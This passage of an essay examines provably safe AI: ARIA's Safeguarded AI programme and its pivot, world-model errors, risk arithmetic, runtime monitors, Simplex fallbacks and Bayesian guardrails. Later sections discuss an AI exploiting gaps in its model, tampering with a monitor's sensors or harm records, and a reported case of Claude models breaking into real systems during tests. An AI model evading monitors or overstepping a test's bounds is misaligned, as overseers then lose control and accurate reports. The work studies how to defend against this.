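The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice has moved from the second kind of problem towards the first. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, described the original plan. A "gatekeeper" AI would work out the consequences of another AI's actions and let it act only within agreed limits. The programme had three strands:

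1. A language for world models, specifications and proofs, with software to check the proofs.
2. Machine learning, to help experts build the models and to train AI controllers that a verifier could check.
3. Applications, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials.

Teams of people were to audit the world models, because everything else would depend on them. Dalrymple also restricted the first applications to areas that scientists already understand and where small errors in the starting conditions do not ruin the forecast. This would exclude most of Dickson's examples. However, the areas under consideration included weather prediction, which is notoriously sensitive to such errors.

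In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. The programme would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. ARIA put the money into the proof tools and broadened their purpose from controlling physical systems to checking software, hardware and informal knowledge.

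ARIA then dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications in favour of cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The plan had relied on that assumption because a gatekeeper protects people only from an AI that has to go through it.

ARIA (2026) reported in April that Dalrymple had handed the programme to Nora Ammann after leading it for almost three years, and had become its technical adviser. Ammann had helped to run the programme from the beginning and also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Kathleen Fisher, who had led DARPA's HACMS programme, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026.

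*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the programme's second thesis, adds that international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely. The new aim is to make society more resilient by using AI to write verified software and, later, verified controllers for physical systems. The thesis still lists power grids, aircraft and water supplies among the systems its modelling language should be able to describe. For climate science and epidemiology, it suggests that proofs may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model can still be inaccurate, as Rushby's advice to aircraft certifiers implies.

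ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for cybersecurity proposals makes its strongest claim about attacks that consist only of "sending bits through wires": if people can specify everything a system might do and prove that it stays within those limits, "there is nothing left for the attacker to find". The claim is narrower than it sounds, because the call excludes physical side channels, misconfigured systems, tampering by suppliers and attackers who trick people. It estimates that the remaining attacks cause 30–40% of the total cost. The Terrapin attack falls within this remaining group, since it also required only sending bits through wires.

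ARIA warns in its call that a specification may be incomplete, that "the threat model may omit real-world attack paths", and that assumptions about the trusted computing base may fail in use. It therefore planned to pay an independent team to attack every verified system. Each project runs in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and proving, one for the attack and one for reviewing the results. By November 2026, ARIA was funding eight projects with £22 million. On its *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA invites further proposals "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions".

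The promises about modelling the physical world have become more modest over time:

| Document | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023 | People can model physical, digital and social systems precisely |
| Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024 | Models will be as detailed as the specification requires, and will include their own uncertainty |
| Dalrymple, first ARIA thesis, 2024 | Experts will audit models of narrow, well-understood systems such as power grids |
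| ARIA, November 2025 | The tools will cover many more subjects than physical control; a verified firewall is the leading idea for a demonstration |
| Ammann, second ARIA thesis, May 2026 | The language will be able to describe complex physical systems; applications to them will follow as the tools mature |
| ARIA, cybersecurity call, May 2026 | The proofs will cover software and possibly hardware, but not physical side channels |

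ARIA moved away from physical applications because AI was advancing quickly and cyberattacks were urgent, which is weak evidence that such applications are impossible. It cancelled the machine-learning strand before anyone could show whether a trained controller with proven safety limits would outperform existing ones. Some early projects continued. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do. Such interviews are a form of validation that a theorem prover cannot perform.

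### Cheaper proofs, harder models

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro divided producing verified software into four steps: discovering the necessary algorithms and knowledge, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. They considered the last two "really hard". They did not list checking a world model against the world as a separate step.

AI has since made the last two steps much easier. ARIA's call cites a 2025 test in which general-purpose language models received 12,504 formal specifications and had to write programs with proofs. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the verification language Dafny and 27% in Lean. By late 2026, AI systems had produced machine-checked proofs of major open problems in mathematics, and Google DeepMind had used AI to write 6.5 million lines of proofs about Signal's software. *From Patching Bugs to Proving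 Them Gone*, an essay from ARIA, discusses whether such tools are ready for a "Y2K-scale effort" to secure critical systems.

An AI can write both a world model and a proof, but it may make the same kind of mistake in the model as a human engineer. The puzzle-playing system that Pan and colleagues tested made this kind of mistake when it misunderstood the rules of its game.

Hatfield-Dodds had argued that a world model, a specification and a verifier do not solve the safety problem because "you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the model matches reality, he said, and he would prefer that people spent the time listing possible dangers and examining each one directly. Replying to Omohundro (2024) in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, on the proponents' own mailing list, Jobst Heitzig similarly wrote that all models are wrong to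 some extent, so it is unclear what the "guarantee" guarantees.

Ammann's thesis accepts much of this. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proof-writing grows, and the thesis includes funding for tools that help people find hidden assumptions. In the thesis, Dickson's question about which machine a proof describes is still an open problem.

Hatfield-Dodds also raised two weaker objections, that modern neural networks are far too large to verify and that proofs which treat a computer's rounded numbers as real numbers are "completely irrelevant". Size is a serious obstacle to proofs about a whole network, but a gatekeeper may only have to check each action that the network proposes. Murray's results for networks that nobody had tampered with suggest that the claim about rounding goes too far.

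Tegmark suggests replacing the network with an ordinary program. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, he described extracting the method that a small network had learned for adding numbers, rewriting it as a program and proving the program correct for all numbers. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such programs can compete with machine learning at the tasks it does best. Addition is also an unusually favourable example, because it can be specified without describing the world.

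Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), claims that the limits on specifying safe behaviour are fundamental, not just practical. One result is that even simplified versions of the task of an AI verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. This result concerns the worst case, and Omohundro had answered similar arguments by saying that engineers need to verify only the systems they design to be easy to verify. CompCert and seL4 show that this can work for software.

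The proponents' best reply to Hatfield-Dodds is that a world model can be useful without being accurate. It can allow for more than will ever happen, as cryptographers do when they assume that an attacker controls the whole network. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people the same way. The model would contain a set of possible behaviours rather than a prediction of what a person will do, and the verifier would have to show that the AI is safe for all of them.

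This works if the set is wide enough to include what people really do and narrow enough that the AI can still do its job. A household robot, one of the paper's examples, might take half a second to stop. If the model assumes that people move at up to 2 m/s, a brisk walk, the robot must stay at least 1 m away from them while it is moving, plus its own stopping distance. If the model allows for a sprinter at 10 m/s, the distance grows to at least 5 m, and the robot can't move in most kitchens while anyone is there. With the 2 m/s limit the robot can work, but the proof doesn't apply when a child runs in faster than that.

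## Ways to limit the damage of a wrong model

A child who runs into the kitchen faster than the model allows may still come to no harm, because the robot may be on the other side of the room. The total risk depends on how likely the model is to be wrong and on how dangerous the system is when it is:

P(harm) = P(harm | model right) × P(model right) + P(harm | model wrong) × P(model wrong),

where the vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a proof limits harm to 10⁻⁹ per hour as long as the model holds. The model has a 1% chance of being wrong, and harm then occurs at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour. The total is about 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 10,000 times the figure in the proof, and nearly all of it comes from the model.

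| Change to the example | Total risk per hour |
|---|---|
| None | about 10⁻⁵ |
| The proof's limit improves from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² | about 10⁻⁵ |
| The chance of a wrong model falls from 1% to 0.1% | about 10⁻⁶ |
| The rate of harm under a wrong model falls from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ | about 10⁻⁷ |

Engineers can make a wrong model less likely by allowing for a wider range of behaviour or considering several models at once, and less dangerous by adding monitors and backup controllers. A stronger proof does not noticeably reduce either the likelihood or the danger.

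The 1% is invented but not especially pessimistic. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same formula to scientific estimates of catastrophic risks. It cites an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get. A report might put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the total probability is just over one in a million.

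Ord and colleagues point out that a second, independent argument for the same conclusion reduces this problem. Two proofs that use the same world model are not independent, because one false assumption in the model can undermine both.

### What testing can add

The total of 10⁻⁵ is an average that reflects uncertainty about which rate of harm a system has. Of a hundred such systems, about 99 would have the proven rate, and one would cause harm about once every thousand hours. Testing could find that one, because it would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of running for 10,000 hours without causing harm. If a system causes no harm in a test of that length, its estimated total falls to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

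Testing helps much less if a wrong model causes harm only once in a million hours. The chance that the model is wrong then adds 10⁻⁸ per hour to the risk, which is ten times the proven limit. Testing for 10,000 hours without harm would barely change that estimate. Tests also provide little evidence about conditions that arise only later, such as Ariane 5's trajectory.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), explained why testing cannot establish failure rates near 10⁻⁹ per hour. A single failure-free run of 10⁹ hours would last about 114,000 years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, they calculated, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear in a system that met a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions.

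Systems that make decisions rarely are a theoretical exception. If a program receives one input a day and can process each in a tenth of a second, engineers could test it on enough inputs in about 16 months. But they would need hundreds of millions of realistic inputs, probably from a simulator, which is another model of the environment.

Engineers cannot avoid the problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting them vote. Voting produces impressive reliability figures only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independent programs would. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concludes that people can scientifically justify only "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

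### Monitors derived from a proof

A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the environment still behaves as the model assumes, and triggers a fallback if it does not. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a way to decide what the monitor should check by deriving the checks from the proof itself.

Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. A controller sets the flow f, which can add or remove up to one litre per second, and it acts at least once every ε seconds. If the tank holds m litres and currently contains x, the proof requires

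−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε.

Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and contains 95, and the controller acts every ten seconds. The flow must then be at most 0.5 litres per second. ModelPlex produces three monitors:

- The *controller monitor* checks each command before the valves move. If the controller asks for one litre per second, the monitor blocks the command, because the tank would overflow before the next check.
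- The *model monitor* compares what happened with what the model predicted. After ten seconds at 0.3 litres per second, the tank should contain 98 litres. If it contains 99, something outside the model, perhaps a leaking valve, is adding water.
- The *prediction monitor* allows for a limited error in advance. If engineers know that the real flow can exceed the commanded flow by up to 0.2 litres per second, this monitor permits only 0.3.

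The prediction monitor is necessary because the model monitor may react too late. If the leak had been larger, the tank could have overflowed before the next measurement. But the prediction monitor relies on a limit to the model's error that people have to supply. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no guarantee is possible if there is no limit to how much the real system can differ from the model.

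The method's main advantage is that a theorem prover derives the checks and proves that passing them is enough for the original safety proof to apply. Checks written by hand are easy to get wrong. For example, an engineer might check only whether the tank has already overflowed, when it is too late for a fallback to prevent it.

A monitor can also raise an alarm when there is no danger. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) proves that a bouncing ball never rises above its starting height, using a model in which the ball loses no speed when it bounces. A real ball loses speed, so it sets off the monitor at its first bounce, although it is even less likely to rise too high. The alarm correctly indicates that the model is wrong, but stopping the system would not make it safer.

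Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, tested a monitor of this kind on simulated vehicles. When the monitor could not approve a command from the unverified controller, the vehicle braked as hard as it could. The model's assumptions generally held in practice, but more aggressive controllers violated them more often. The guarantee also required accurate sensors and a safe route, so a vehicle that followed its path perfectly could still hit an obstacle if the route planner had sent it through one.

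A model monitor would probably have caught the false readings on Qantas flight 72. The angle of attack reported by one unit jumped from about 2.3° to 50.6° almost instantly, which no realistic model of an A330 in level flight would allow. The computers could then have ignored the reading and not moved the elevators.

The same technique would probably not have helped at Warsaw. For nine seconds, the sensors showed that one landing-gear leg was not compressed, as they would if the aircraft were still partly airborne. The readings fitted the designers' model, so they would not have triggered a monitor's alarm. Even with an alarm, opening the spoilers would have been dangerous if the aircraft had still been flying.

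### A simple controller in reserve

ModelPlex and the older Simplex architecture both need a safe fallback. Simplex combines a sophisticated but unverified controller, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs, a slow one that has been verified and a fast one that is too complicated to verify. The system lets the fast program rearrange a list but not add, remove or change any items. It then checks that the list is in order, which takes little time. If the list is out of order or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts it instead. The result is always correct, even if the fast program has many bugs.

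Engineers often can't tell whether a steering command is the best one, so Simplex accepts a command if the simple controller could still recover afterwards.

Suppose a warehouse robot drives towards a wall at 4 m/s. Its simple controller can only brake, at 2 m/s², and the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds. The robot needs 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 m to stop and can travel another 0.4 m between checks. The monitor must therefore switch to the simple controller while the wall is at least 4.4 m away.

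This calculation also relies on an environment model. If oil on the floor reduces the braking to only 1 m/s², the robot needs 8.4 m to stop. It will start braking at the calculated distance and hit the wall at about 2.8 m/s. This can happen even if the braking program is simple and completely verified.

Caution also limits a Simplex system, because the sophisticated controller can operate only where engineers have shown that the simple one could recover. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) loosen this limit by giving a mobile robot several trusted controllers and calculating the safe region for its current situation. Their system kept the robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults and when a controller that had learned by imitation made mistakes.

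Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight-control software is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses rules from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft in conditions where the secondary controller could take over. Sha describes the design but doesn't report any flight on which the pilots needed the backup, so the example doesn't show how often the backup prevents an accident.

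Simplex could probably have saved the first Ariane 5, whose backup inertial unit ran the same program as the active one. A simpler backup, with only the functions needed in flight, would have left out the alignment function that caused the overflow. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for supervising AI agents, draws a similar lesson from nuclear power stations. It identifies software faults shared by identical copies as the main reason digital backups fail together, and different designs as the usual defence.

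Simplex would not have stopped GoFetch, the attack that extracted cryptographic keys through a processor's prefetcher. The program under attack behaved normally, so a monitor watching its results would not have triggered a switch. Switching after the attacker had the key would have been too late to keep it secret.

The Boeing 737 MAX also shows why engineers must protect the backup from the faults it is meant to handle. Sha requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple one. On the 737 MAX, the pilots were the backup, and the sensor fault that triggered MCAS also confused them.

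### Models that allow many behaviours

Monitors and backups respond after the environment has departed from the model. Engineers can also make this less likely by modelling a set of possible behaviours, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest doing for people. Platzer describes programs in which a car ahead may accelerate or brake at any moment, and a proof must cover every combination of these choices.

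Designing for a wider range of conditions can have only small drawbacks. At the level crossing, the gate needs 20 seconds to close, so the fastest train in the model must take at least 20 seconds to travel from the sensor to the road. To allow for trains at 60 m/s, the railway would have to move the sensor from 1,000 m to 1,200 m from the road. A slow train at 20 m/s would then take 60 seconds to arrive instead of 50, so drivers would wait ten seconds longer.

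How much usefulness a system loses by allowing for any user behavior depends on which requests it can reject. Sha mentions pumps that let hospital patients give themselves morphine by pressing a button. Engineers can allow for any sequence of presses because the pump can ignore them once the patient has reached the dose limit. No sequence can make the pump exceed that limit, but the morphine is less effective for a patient who needs more.

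An aircraft's collision-avoidance system cannot control how pilots respond. No advisory is safe against every response a pilot might make, so modeling a wider set of responses would not have been enough to prevent the collision at Überlingen.

A model that allowed a wider set of network behaviours probably would have prevented the Chapar bug in which a duplicated message overwrote newer data. If the model had allowed the network to deliver any message twice, the proof would have failed until the programmers handled duplicates. Handling them takes little extra work, because a server can recognise a message it has already processed.

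Engineers can make a model so cautious that the only provably safe action is to do nothing. Bohrer and colleagues note that a motionless robot is technically safe but never reaches its goal, so they also proved that their vehicle always has a permitted way to continue to its destination. To allow for steering errors, they widened the path into a band, so the vehicle could deviate within it without having to stop.

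### Many models at once

A set of behaviours still belongs to one model, and engineers may not know which model to use. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI keep many candidate theories of the world. Each theory starts with a weight, called its prior, and gains weight when it predicts new observations better than the others. Before the AI acts, a guardrail uses the theories to estimate the risk and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

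The simplest estimate is a weighted average. Suppose three theories have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%. The first two predict no harm from an action, and the third predicts a 50% chance. The average is 5%, so a guardrail with a 10% limit would allow the action. If the third theory is true, the real risk is ten times the estimate.

Bengio and colleagues therefore use the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. They prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

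P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the plausible theories.

A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of all theories at least as likely, itself included. The proof requires α to be smaller than δ, the allowed chance of failure, times the true theory's prior weight. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, so if the true theory started with a weight of 1 in 1,000, α must be below 1 in 20,000. With α that small, the guardrail has to consider some very unlikely theories. Nobody knows in advance which theory is true, so people have to guess how small α should be.

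One test of the idea used a simulated slot machine with ten levers that explodes if a payout is too high. The AI knows some features of each lever but has to learn how they affect the payouts. With a small α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but the AI earned little. Raising α let more actions through, and at large values the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

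The experiment also included a guardrail that knew the true theory. Even this one allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per action, because small risks add up. If an AI takes 25 actions that each have a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%.

Keeping several theories could have helped the puzzle-playing AI that produced machine-checked proofs from mistaken rules. It blamed a failed shot on limited range, when the terrain was the cause. If it had kept both explanations, it would have had reason to test them before stating the smallest winning budget.

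The method would probably have missed Hertzbleed, the attack that recovered a key from changes in a processor's speed. The bound holds only if the true theory has a prior above zero. Until researchers recognised that the numbers in a calculation could measurably affect the processor's speed, a list of theories about constant-time code would probably have omitted that effect. More data would only have increased the weight of the best theory on the list.

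### Does the record carry over to advanced AI?

These techniques work best where a few measurable quantities determine whether a system is safe. For example, a robot can measure its distance from a wall ten times a second. By contrast, an AI that gives medical advice may affect a patient's health months later, and no sensor can detect which part of the world model was wrong.

*What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) points out that engineers approve a self-driving car for certain conditions, so the car has to keep checking whether those conditions still apply and work out what a change means for safety. Models that learn to predict what usually happens are not necessarily good at this. For example, human drivers slow down in fog, so a model might learn from traffic records that fog causes few serious crashes. A self-driving car that relied on this pattern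 and did not slow down could crash.

The machines in these accidents also did not search for actions that exploited errors in their models. The Ariane 5 software did not choose a trajectory because it would cause an overflow. An advanced AI that searches for the highest-scoring action might choose one that scores well only because the model is wrong about its effects, even if the AI has no wish to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues include a version of this in their list of open problems, asking how to ensure that an AI has not learned to find loopholes in the program that estimates its risk.

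If an AI reliably finds and exploits any gap in its model, a harmful gap will almost certainly lead to harm. A 1% chance that such a gap exists then means about a 1% chance of harm, however small a probability the proof gives. For this kind of AI, the history of security protocols is a better guide than the history of aviation, because attackers also search for gaps.

The search might extend to the safeguards, since an AI could try to influence the sensors that a monitor uses or the records of whether it has done harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that while the records are accurate, data cannot distinguish "harm occurred" from "somebody recorded harm". Their cautious guardrail could keep both theories and treat tampering as harmful, which might prevent the first attempt at tampering. It would lose this protection if it dropped the true theory too early.

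A fallback also needs a safe state to put the system in. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the simple backup controller typically stops the machine or performs a basic safe manoeuvre. This suits a warehouse robot, but switching off an AI that balances a power grid could cause a blackout. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the backup only has to keep the system safe, not do everything the learned controller does. For a power grid, engineers could keep a conventional control program ready, at least until the AI has changed the grid so much that the old program can no longer run it.

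Some AI actions can't be stopped or reversed once taken. For example, nobody can recall a dangerous design once an AI has published it, so the check has to come before the action. *GURU* proposes this kind of check for engineering work, in which AI agents suggest answers, established programs such as orbit calculators provide trusted results, and a set of rules determines which to use. The approach is most promising for questions that a conventional program can answer, and no comparable program exists for checking whether a persuasive essay will cause a riot.

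Advanced AI, which the engineers in the older cases did not have, can also read thousands of pages of requirements, look for unstated assumptions and build simulations to test them. An AI reviewer might have compared the A320's landing logic with the manual's advice to fly faster in windshear, or checked whether Ariane 5's trajectory stayed within limits from Ariane 4. AI agents have already found bugs in verified software and in a proof checker, which suggests they could make this work much cheaper.

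AI systems may be less reliable at questioning assumptions while they pursue a task. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported in September 2026 that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that people had wrongly assumed were cut off from the internet. The models had tended to discount evidence that the systems were real. The case did not involve a proof, but it is a reason not to rely on an AI to notice that its model of the environment is false.

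A separate AI reviewer would help, but it might miss the same errors as the first, especially if developers trained both similarly. People working separately wrote the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, yet the programs still failed on many of the same inputs. Engineers could measure part of this problem by planting false assumptions in a model and counting how many the reviewer finds. Experts on the Maeslant barrier did something similar when they gave the verification team a property that the experts knew was false. If a reviewer misses 10 of 100 planted errors, engineers at least know that it overlooks about a tenth of the mistakes they can think of.
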